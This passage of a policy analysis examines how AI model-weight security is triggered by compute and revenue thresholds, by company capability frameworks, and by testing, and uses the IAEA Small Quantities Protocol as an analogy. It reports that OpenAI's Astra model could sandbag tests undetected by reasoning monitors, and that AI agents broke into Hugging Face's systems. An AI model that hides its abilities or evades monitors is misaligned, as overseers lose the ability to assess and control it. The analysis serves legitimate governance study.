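The revenue threshold most clearly misses well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without offering a product. Such a laboratory becomes a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it cannot become a large frontier developer until it, or a company that controls it, starts to earn revenue. It could afford very good security, and a threshold based on research spending, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's, could include it.

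Closed models from smaller firms can fall below both thresholds. The French company Mistral released its Medium 3 model in May 2025 without publishing the weights, but let business customers run it on their own machines. Mistral's revenue in 2024 was well under $500 million, and it has not said how much compute the model took. If it took less than 10^26 operations, the three laws would not apply to the model at all. There is no sign that Medium 3 was hazardous, but a hazardous model below the compute threshold would also fall outside the laws.

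A strong model can fall far below the compute threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek published the weights, but a firm that trained a similar model and kept it private would have no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

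### Licensees, fine-tuners and buyers

The three laws apply only to developers, so they don't require a cloud company, licensee, government contractor or outside evaluator that trained nothing to protect the weights, even if it holds a complete copy.

Fine-tuning a frontier model would not usually bring a developer under the California and New York definitions. The model's total includes the compute from the original training run, but the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass 10^26 operations. A thirty-person firm that licenses a model and uses 10^22 operations to adapt it to biology would not qualify. SB 1047 would have reached somewhat further. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. That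 would have included a large company's adaptation but not the small firm's.

A sale could have a similar effect. If a developer went bankrupt and another company bought the weights but not the business, the buyer would hold a frontier model without having trained one. New York requires a large developer to renew its ownership statement when a frontier model changes hands, so the state would learn of at least some sales. It also penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current statement on file, but this clause is a weak basis for regulating licensees because the act doesn't define "large frontier model" and the duty to file falls on large frontier developers. The statement also covers ownership and contact details, not security.

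A large developer's own plan could indirectly extend security requirements to the other holders of its weights. The developer could promise in the plan to send weights only to licensees that meet a given security level, and the attorney general could penalise it for breaking that promise. This would resemble the export condition in the nuclear convention, except that the developer would choose whether to make the promise.

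### What a count of training operations leaves out

SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which fixes part of the problem that OpenAI's o1 exposed. It doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer a question, and no law could sensibly count that in advance, because the user decides how much to use.

If more computing on each answer can make up for less training, that matters more after a theft than before one. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 operations can match one trained with 10^26 by using a hundred times as much computing on each answer. At RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the thief would still pay less than fifty cents per thousand. This would make the model expensive for a business with millions of customers, but not for somebody who wants help with a single attack. The compute threshold would treat the two models differently even though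 the thief could get the same answers from either.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, creates another gap because the smaller model acquires many of the same abilities at much lower cost. New York's original act covered distilled versions of frontier models if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the general threshold. The amended definitions no longer mention distillation.

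This gap affects large developers too. The framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models, which excludes a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 operations. A company with $5 billion in revenue would therefore have to cover its largest model but not a smaller distilled model with similar dangerous abilities. Both sets of weights may be on the same protected network, but the smaller file is easier to steal because it takes less time to copy out, and a thief would need less hardware to run it.

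Specialised models are outside the laws for another reason. The definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and general output, so a model trained only on genetic sequences to produce only genetic sequences would not qualify, and would be exempt at any level of compute or revenue.

### The same ability for less compute

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so the compute threshold misses more of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, which is a nearly threefold fall each year. The figures below compare that rate with a much faster one for an ability that takes exactly 10^26 operations today. The costs assume that 10^26 operations cost $100 million and that the price of computing does not change.

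| Time from now | Falling threefold a year | Cost | Falling sixteenfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | 3.9 × 10^23 | $390,000 |

Two years from now, training the model would cost the small firm in the earlier example more than half of its $20 million annual revenue at the threefold rate, or about 2 percent at the sixteenfold rate. In both cases the model would be far below the threshold, and the firm would have no duties under any of the three laws. These figures cover only computing. The firm would also need data and people who know the newer methods, so the full cost would be higher and small firms would probably reach this capability later than the table implies.

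Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover more and more models that pose no danger. At the faster rate, the threshold would have to be about 250 times lower after two years to still cover this ability, and many ordinary commercial models would exceed it.

A dollar threshold makes the problem worse. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so a rule that exempts training runs below that cost exempts larger models. If the price had halved, SB 1047 would in effect have applied only to models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations. According to Inside Global Tech, the state could have adjusted the bill's compute threshold from 2027 but not its dollar threshold. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore not have covered dangerous models that cost less than $100 million to train. SB 53's revenue threshold does not rise with inflation, so more firms will cross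 it over time as their sales grow, whether or not their models have become more dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

Forecasts suggest that a fixed compute threshold will cover many more models than it does now. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that by the end of 2028, 45 to 148 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and 103 to 306 with more than 10^25, the threshold the European Union uses (both 90 percent ranges). They expected each year to add more models than the year before. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover more models than a regulator with a small staff can oversee, while still missing some dangerous models trained with less compute.

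Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change through 2028. This threshold would suit a regulator that wants to study the frontier, but it is a poor fit for weight security because it would rise with each record training run. A hazardous model could drop below it while remaining just as capable and just as valuable to a thief.

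Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a first filter, without claiming that they measure danger accurately. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute is the best first filter available because it correlates with ability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. They thought a regulator should use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, such as a test for dangerous abilities, but should not rely on it alone to decide what protection a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replied that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work well.

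The evidence from real developers fits both views. A compute threshold is a good way to identify the most capable models, because frontier companies keep using more compute. But low compute is weak evidence that a model is safe, as the DeepSeek calculation and the effect of distillation show. Many false alarms are acceptable if they lead only to a cheap test, so the threshold for testing should be well below the one for requiring SL3 or SL4.

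SB 53 partly follows this advice. It uses compute to help decide which developers must explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they match their precautions to the results. The revenue threshold departs from the advice because it exempts developers below it from this requirement before anyone has looked at their models, and revenue doesn't measure what a model can do.

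## Whether a model's hazard can be established before it must be protected

A developer has to guard a model's weights from the day it has them, but only testing shows what the model can do. A capability threshold can therefore trigger security in time only if somebody runs the right tests early. The three state laws don't base security requirements on what a model can do, so most of the evidence on whether capability thresholds work comes from companies' own policies.

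### From a threshold to a duty

Anthropic describes the principle behind its first policy, from September 2023, as "if-then". If a model exceeds a defined level of ability, the company should adopt stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in more detail.

OpenAI identifies how a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then describes the ability that would make this harm significantly more likely. For biological weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so the threshold does not move as open-weight models improve.

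The next step is automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold. To approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and the company's board can reverse it.

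A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold needs the company's "High" security controls, which include access limited by job, approval from several people for changes to critical infrastructure, security staff on call at all hours and regular outside audits. The next threshold, "Critical", covers capabilities that create a new kind of threat. For these, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

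| Company and text | Ability | Security | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, automates serious cyberattacks, or acts as a strong research assistant for every OpenAI researcher | OpenAI's High controls | Company requirement |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical, in any of the same three areas | Not yet specified | Halt development until it is |
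| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3, against most attackers but not states or sophisticated insiders | Company requirement, since replaced |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Dramatically speeds up AI development | ASL-4, against states, with details to follow | Company requirement, since replaced |
| Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Revised thresholds, including one for novel chemical and biological weapons | Goals in a published roadmap | Aims, with no assured level |
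| Google DeepMind, 2025 texts | Significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | About SL2 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 texts | Greatly speeds up AI research, or automates it fully | About SL3, or SL4 if fully automated | Recommendation |

Three of the largest developers disagree on how well to guard a model that helps novices make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's recommendation would keep out a capable professional hacker, Anthropic's ASL-3 aimed to stop most criminal groups as well, and OpenAI names no class of attacker. Hazard-based tiering should give equally dangerous models equal protection, but these voluntary policies don't, and a law would have to choose one level.

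The companies' policies also leave room for weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar clause, and Google DeepMind says its own adoption may depend on what other companies do. A voluntary policy probably needs an exception like this, since guarding one copy achieves little if a rival leaves an equivalent model exposed. But the exception also lets the least careful developer lower the others' standards.

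Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy, four of them from February to May 2026. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Under it, the company publishes safety goals and reports that quantify the risk of its deployed models. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

### Claude Opus 4 and protection without proof

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 because it was unsure whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The company therefore had to protect a model unless it could show that the model was safely below the thresholds. The rule covered stored models as well as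 deployed ones, which matters because a thief can copy a model that nobody has released.

Anthropic could apply ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them because it had prepared in advance. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, it published the controls it planned for ASL-3, many of which it already had in place. Staff would need a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval to access the weights, and that access would be temporary. The company also planned to put fake weights on its network as bait for intruders.

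Anthropic changed the standard just before having to meet it. Version 2.2, effective eight days before the launch, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the timing suggests that it could not meet the earlier wording. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic published it, but they could not check whether the company's security met either version.

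### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to designation

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced for the first time that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in one of its models, Astra, which it had not yet released. Its evidence was a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. A model is Critical in this area if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

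Without waiting for a firmer finding, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for model weights, isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

A second pause overlapped with this one. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while the company hardened its research systems. On 18 August, OpenAI had not yet moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the new environments, and its largest planned training run was on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August.

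OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation formal on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

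The formal finding came 25 days after the first announcement. If stronger protection had depended on that finding, Astra's weights would have gone without it in the meantime. But the weights already existed before 7 August, perhaps with the same abilities, and pausing a training run does not protect checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves on a server during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the model came out on 3 September, lists encryption of checkpoints.

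It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule to halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had pointed out that the company had not specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that the threshold had been theoretical until Astra. The company then worked out new requirements while the model was in development, stopped the work that did not meet them and continued some that did. The partial pause was enough if those requirements amount to the missing Critical standard; otherwise, all development of Astra should have stopped once the model reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August.

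### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check parts of the claim about Astra's abilities. The software's maintainers could confirm that the two new flaws were real, since OpenAI was disclosing the flaws to them. The company also promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. An ordinary customer could not reproduce the published scores, because OpenAI obtained them with a special level of access.

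Nobody could confirm from the published documents how well OpenAI protected the weights, because the documents leave out how many copies existed, who could read them and what class of attacker the new controls should stop. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credits OpenAI with unusually good disclosure but observes that OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold itself and assessed it on its own scale. Outsiders cannot tell whether that threshold matches a level at another developer.

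California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, so it may matter which document contains a promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, but says the *Preparedness Framework* also includes internal practices that go beyond current law. A promise about Critical models might therefore be voluntary even for a company the law covers.

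### Abilities that appear during training

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties will probably emerge while a developer is training a model, which is also when they are hardest to assess. There may not even be a definite answer to whether the model is dangerous until training ends. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by having the company test a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release.

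Testing more often has limited benefit. Anthropic used to test at least every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted better results. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Its first policy had also called for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before further training produced a dangerous ability. Anthropic later reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods.

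A regulator could instead classify a model provisionally before training begins. It could base the classification on planned training compute, which is an imperfect measure of danger, or on the closest model already tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had reached High in cybersecurity, so a more capable successor such as Astra could have started at High without any new test. The comparison would not have shown that Astra would reach Critical, but it would have set a minimum classification.

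It is easier to tell that one model is more capable than another than to prove that either is safe, and Anthropic has used a comparison of this kind for a different duty. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed that threshold.

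Provisional protection is worth its cost if p × q × H is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model is hazardous, q is the yearly chance of a theft that the security would prevent, H is the harm from that theft, and C is the yearly cost of the security. In the earlier example, q was 5 percent, H was $1 billion and C was $10 million, so the security is worth its cost when p is above 20 percent. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, that threshold falls to 2 percent. A regulator therefore need not show that a model is probably dangerous before requiring protection.

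### How much a clean test proves

OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. People find better prompts and tools after testing ends, and testers make mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

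A model might also hide an ability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without the company's monitors detecting it, even though they read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is not evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but it means the company could not rely on those monitors to catch the behaviour. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome such underperformance, or for a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

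Suppose 20 of 100 untested models are hazardous. A test catches 80 percent of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Chance that a cleared model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 80 | – |
| Cleared by one test | 4 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Cleared by two independent tests | 0.8 | 64.8 | 1.2% |

One clean result is enough to lift the duty if a theft would do $1 billion of harm, because 5.3 percent is below the 20 percent at which security pays for itself. If the harm would be $10 billion, the holder would need a second test. That test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, since two teams that use the same weak prompts will probably miss the same model.

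This is a good argument for tests by a public institute with its own methods. The UK's AI Security Institute is one, and it has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such an institute also has no product to sell, although it may depend on the developer for access.

### Facilities that take years to build

OpenAI needed days to suspect that Astra was Critical and less than a month to decide. Secure buildings and isolated networks take much longer to build. Even Anthropic, which has worked on weight security for years, set July 2027 as the target for its broad round of improvements. If a developer starts building these protections only after a test finds a hazard, it will have a dangerous model and inadequate security for most of the time it takes to build them.

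This problem remains even though OpenAI responded quickly. The company restarted its large training run three weeks after the Astra announcement, but it already had a large security operation, and the changes it describes mostly concern software and networks. The changes still caused what OpenAI calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A small developer might not have the staff or spare computers for this.

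OpenAI's framework tells staff to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, which gives them some time to prepare. Provisional classification gives more time, because the developer can build its defences or rent space from a secure host before the first training run. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready when a model needed them, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for interim measures until they were.

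The easiest interim measure is to stop using the model, encrypt its weights, and keep the file offline with the key stored somewhere else. Even a small firm could do this in a day or two, and the file would then be far harder to steal than weights on machines that serve customers. But the firm could not train or sell the model in the meantime.

### Tests for holders who cannot run them

Specialists develop OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, which cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent. Deeper studies can include laboratory work. A company of thirty people is unlikely to have the skills for this work. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so even the largest developers cannot test for everything.

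A small licensee usually would not need to test the model, because the developer could tell it the model's classification and required security level. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes or distils from one below High, unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in ability. A law could let licensees rely on the same presumption. It should not apply to a firm that fine-tunes a model on dangerous biological data, since that could make the old classification wrong.

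Small firms that train their own models would need outside help testing them, probably from a public institute. The institute could run many of its tests remotely, which avoids creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Some tests would need more than ordinary access, because a thief can retrain a stolen model and a realistic test may have to do the same.

Testing delays could become a serious problem. If an institute receives five models a month but can test only two, 36 will be waiting after a year. Under a presumption of hazard, the developers of those models would have to pay for full security until the tests were done. The institute could test small firms' models first, or the government could pay for a secure host while those firms wait.

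### The reward for not looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a duty that begins with a dangerous finding gives developers a reason to avoid making one. They add that this could be especially damaging because the public currently depends on those developers for much of what it knows about the risks of advanced AI.

The figures from the testing example show how strong the incentive is. The test flags 24 of the 100 models, of which 16 are hazardous and eight are harmless. If the test costs $500,000 and full security costs $10 million a year, a developer that tests would pay an average of $2.9 million in the first year.

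| Rule | Expected cost if the developer tests | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Duty begins with a dangerous finding | $2.9 million | Nothing |
| Duty applies until tests clear the model | $2.9 million | $10 million |

A presumption of hazard therefore reverses the incentive but doesn't make the test cheaper. It also gives the developer a new reason to choose a weak test that the model will pass. OpenAI's framework doesn't remove that temptation, because the company chooses the tests and interprets the results. A legal presumption would need approved test methods and an assessor whom the developer cannot replace after a bad result. The developer would also have to report new evidence after the model passed, since a passing result can go out of date.

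The Astra case is some evidence that a developer will test for a hazard even when finding one would hurt its business. OpenAI tested the model, announced its doubts within a day and accepted delays. But it did so under its own policy, and while Congress and the press were watching it closely after the Hugging Face attack. A company that sells security tools also has a commercial reason to show that its models are good at hacking. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave the same rating to a model it built to find and exploit flaws for vetted customers. No developer has a similar reason to advertise that its model can help make a biological weapon.

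### A small laboratory halfway through training

Suppose the thirty-person firm in the earlier example starts a six-month training run on 1 January 2027. Tests on 1 February find nothing. Tests on 1 April, halfway through the run, show that the model can give substantial help with making a biological weapon. The model gained this ability on 1 March, but the firm doesn't know that.

| Date | Duty begins with the finding | Provisional duty from the start |
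|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Training starts under light protection | Training starts at a secure host |
| 1 March | The dangerous ability appears in poorly guarded weights | The ability appears in well-guarded weights |
| 1 April | The firm finds it, stops training and looks for a host | The firm finds it and can continue |
| 1 May | The weights reach a secure host | No change |
| 1 January 2028 | The firm's own secure facilities would be ready, had it built them | No change |

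If the yearly chance of theft is, as before, 10 percent for a weak holder and 1 percent for a strong one, the chance of theft between 1 March and the end of the year is 0.8 percent under the provisional duty, 2.4 percent if the firm moves the weights to a host on 1 May, and 8.4 percent if it keeps them on its own servers while it builds.

The firm could also encrypt the weights and take them offline on 1 April. The model would be exposed for only a month, and the chance of theft would be about 0.9 percent, nearly as low as under the provisional duty. But the firm would have spent half its training budget on a model it could not finish or sell, and its investors might press it to carry on. A rule that relied on this measure would need a regulator able to enforce it.

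Alternatively, the firm could delete every copy made since 1 February and resume from the checkpoint that passed. That would waste two months of computing, and the firm would have to remove whatever training data produced the ability, if it could identify that data. The firm also could not delete a copy that a thief took in March.

The provisional duty is expensive when the model turns out to be harmless. If final tests cleared the model on 1 August, the firm would have paid for seven months of unnecessary security. At $10 million a year, that is $5.8 million, or 29 percent of its annual revenue. With a 20 percent chance of hazard, four firms would bear this cost for each one whose model needed the protection, and with a 2 percent chance, 49 would.

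## The IAEA Small Quantities Protocol as a test of a lighter tier

Full protection from the first day of training is expensive when most models turn out to be harmless, so a regulator may prefer to give lighter duties to holders who seem to have nothing dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has had a tier like this since 1971. Its Small Quantities Protocol (SQP) suspends most of these checks in states with little or no nuclear material. For more than thirty years, the suspended checks included those that could have shown whether a state qualified.

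### The agreement behind the protocol

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under a full agreement, the state sends an initial report of all its nuclear material. It then keeps accounts of the material and gives the agency the design of any reactor or other nuclear facility. Inspectors check the accounts against the material and install cameras to detect movement or tampering between visits. Each year the agency judges whether the state's material stayed in peaceful use.

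A lighter tier frees inspectors for the states that matter most, because they can spend less time in countries with no reactor and more in countries that have one. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, the IAEA had 251 inspectors in 2004 and was responsible for 923 facilities and other locations.

Safeguards are meant to catch a government that diverts its own material to weapons, whereas the 1979 convention on physical protection covers theft. The SQP did not reduce any state's duty to guard its plutonium, so it provides no evidence about how well light security resists theft. It does provide evidence about how to sort holders into tiers.

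### One kilogram of plutonium, ten tonnes of uranium

The IAEA published a standard text for the protocol in 1974. *Proactive or Reactive*, Mayhew's study of attempts to reform safeguards, gives its two conditions. The state could not have nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor or a fuel plant, and its total holdings had to stay within the limits in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements. The main limit was one kilogram of "special fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.

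The table compares these limits with the IAEA's "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive.

| Material | Limit for one state | Significant quantity | States at the limit needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 8 |
| Highly enriched uranium (mass of uranium-235) | 1 kg | 25 kg | 25 |
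| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 1 |
| Depleted uranium, at or below 0.5% uranium-235 | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1 |

The first two rows share a single limit of one kilogram. Uranium enriched to below 20 percent counts for less than its uranium-235 content because the rules multiply its weight by five times the square of the enrichment. For example, 80 kilograms of uranium at 5 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, counts as one kilogram.

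The plutonium limit was well below one significant quantity. Eight states would have had to pool their full allowances of a kilogram each to reach that amount. But the limit applied to each state separately, and nothing capped the total. If all 76 states with a protocol in force in 2005 had held a kilogram each, they would together have had nine and a half significant quantities, though most of them probably held no plutonium.

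The limit for natural uranium left no margin, because a state could hold ten tonnes, which is a whole significant quantity, and stay in the lighter tier. But nobody can make a bomb from natural uranium without first enriching it or using it in a reactor to produce plutonium. Both routes need a facility, so the uranium limit depended on the rule that kept states with working facilities out of the tier.

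Mayhew notes that Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, had shown that even amounts below the limits could be useful in work on weapons.

### A tier that states joined on their own word

The original text suspended both the requirement to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia explain in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* that the agency would agree to a protocol unless it had information that called the state's eligibility into question. GAO found that the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors had approved the protocols without having the agency verify that the states met the conditions.

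A state with three kilograms of plutonium, three times the limit, would not qualify for the protocol and would owe the IAEA a full report. But if it claimed to qualify, it would send no report and receive no inspectors, and the agency would have to learn about the plutonium from another source. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia point out that state reports and field visits normally supply the vast majority of the information behind the agency's conclusions.

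The fertiliser company in West, Texas, broke a reporting rule by not telling federal officials about its ammonium nitrate, but the protocol excused a state with 900 grams of plutonium from reporting it.

The rule on facilities had a similar weakness. A state did not have to notify the IAEA of a new facility until six months before it brought nuclear material in. It could therefore spend years building a reactor without giving the agency the design, and the agency had no right to check on progress.

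A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, only partly filled the gap. The IAEA drew it up after the discoveries in Iraq to give inspectors more information and access, but it was voluntary for states. In mid-2005, only 20 of the 75 states with an SQP in force also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*. Even in those 20, the agency could not demand an initial report or verify one.

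### ElBaradei's report and the Saudi signature

IAEA staff had discussed the problem informally in the 1990s, and the agency raised it with the Board in its safeguards report for 2003. In May 2005, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board it could either abolish SQPs, by approving no more and asking states to give up existing ones, or keep the lighter tier and revise the protocol's text. He preferred abolition because every state would then have to send regular accounts and accept routine inspections.

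The Board's next meeting opened on 13 June. Three days later, while the Board was considering the shortcomings of the Small Quantities Protocol, Saudi Arabia signed one. At the time, the IAEA was investigating Saudi Arabia as one of several possible customers of the smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official. The Arms Control Association reports that the timing concerned some Board members, including the United States.

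The signature also has an innocent explanation. Saudi Arabia had joined the NPT in 1988, and Washington had been urging it to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Saudi foreign ministry stated that the country had no nuclear facilities, reactors or fissionable material, and the IAEA had found no evidence of secret nuclear work there. But under the original text, the agency could not check the ministry's statement.

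According to the IAEA's announcement, the Board agreed in June that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, although GAO dates this finding to September. The Board did not choose a remedy until 20 September, when it decided to keep the protocol but change it.

| | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | No nuclear material in a facility | No existing or planned facility |
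| Initial report | Not required | Required |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build or authorise it |
| Inspections | None | The IAEA may inspect |

The Board left the limits on quantity unchanged. The revised wording, in the IAEA's *Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), still spares states with small holdings a good deal of work. It suspends all but 30 articles in the detailed part of the agreement. A state may also combine its reports on imports and exports into one annual report.

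After several governments commented, the agency's staff dropped two more duties that ElBaradei's draft had kept. An IAEA official said in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* that these duties would have added nothing substantial, and that the agency did not want to seem to impose unintended obligations.

The Board had thus considered a uniform duty but chosen a lighter tier with better checks. Later results suggest that this was enough for the agency's purposes. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had protocols based on the original text. It therefore reached a conclusion for every state on the revised text without the routine inspections that ElBaradei wanted. These conclusions are not proof, however, as GAO reports that safeguards experts have warned that a determined country can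 still hide a weapons programme, even under stronger agreements.

### Two decades of conversion

The Board could immediately stop offering the original text to new applicants, but it could not rewrite protocols that states had already signed. Each of those states had to accept the new text in an exchange of letters. According to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, several ministries may have to approve the change, and it takes effect only when the IAEA acknowledges an original paper letter, usually from the head of state or the foreign minister.

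| Date | States with a protocol in operation | Still on the original text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 76 | 76 |
| September 2020 | 94 | 31 |
| April 2022 | 96 | 26 |
| June 2025 | 99 | 13 |

At least 45 states changed or gave up the original protocol in the first fifteen years, about three a year. In September 2020, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote to the remaining 31 and asked them to do the same. He told the Board that the original version was "simply not adequate" (IAEA, 2020). Over the next five years, 18 of the 31 changed or gave up their protocols, nearly four a year. That is only slightly faster than before, but these states had not acted on fifteen years of earlier requests.

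Many of the delays probably had mundane causes. At the end of 2021, a quarter of all states with an SQP in operation had not named a contact for safeguards matters, according to Mayhew and Pirnavskaia. A government with no nuclear programme has little reason to prioritize a protocol about nuclear material.

The IAEA could not compel these states to change, but it could decline to draw a safeguards conclusion for them. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) states that the agency can no longer draw one for any state on the original text, partly because so much time has passed since the Board's decision. Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia accepted the revised text in the year to June 2025. Losing the conclusion may have encouraged some of them, as may five years of letters and visits.

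Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in the same year. It had signed about three months before the Board closed the original text to new applicants, and it formally kept the lighter duties for more than 19 years. During that time it began building a small research reactor in Riyadh. Under the revised text, it would have left the lighter tier when it decided to build the reactor.

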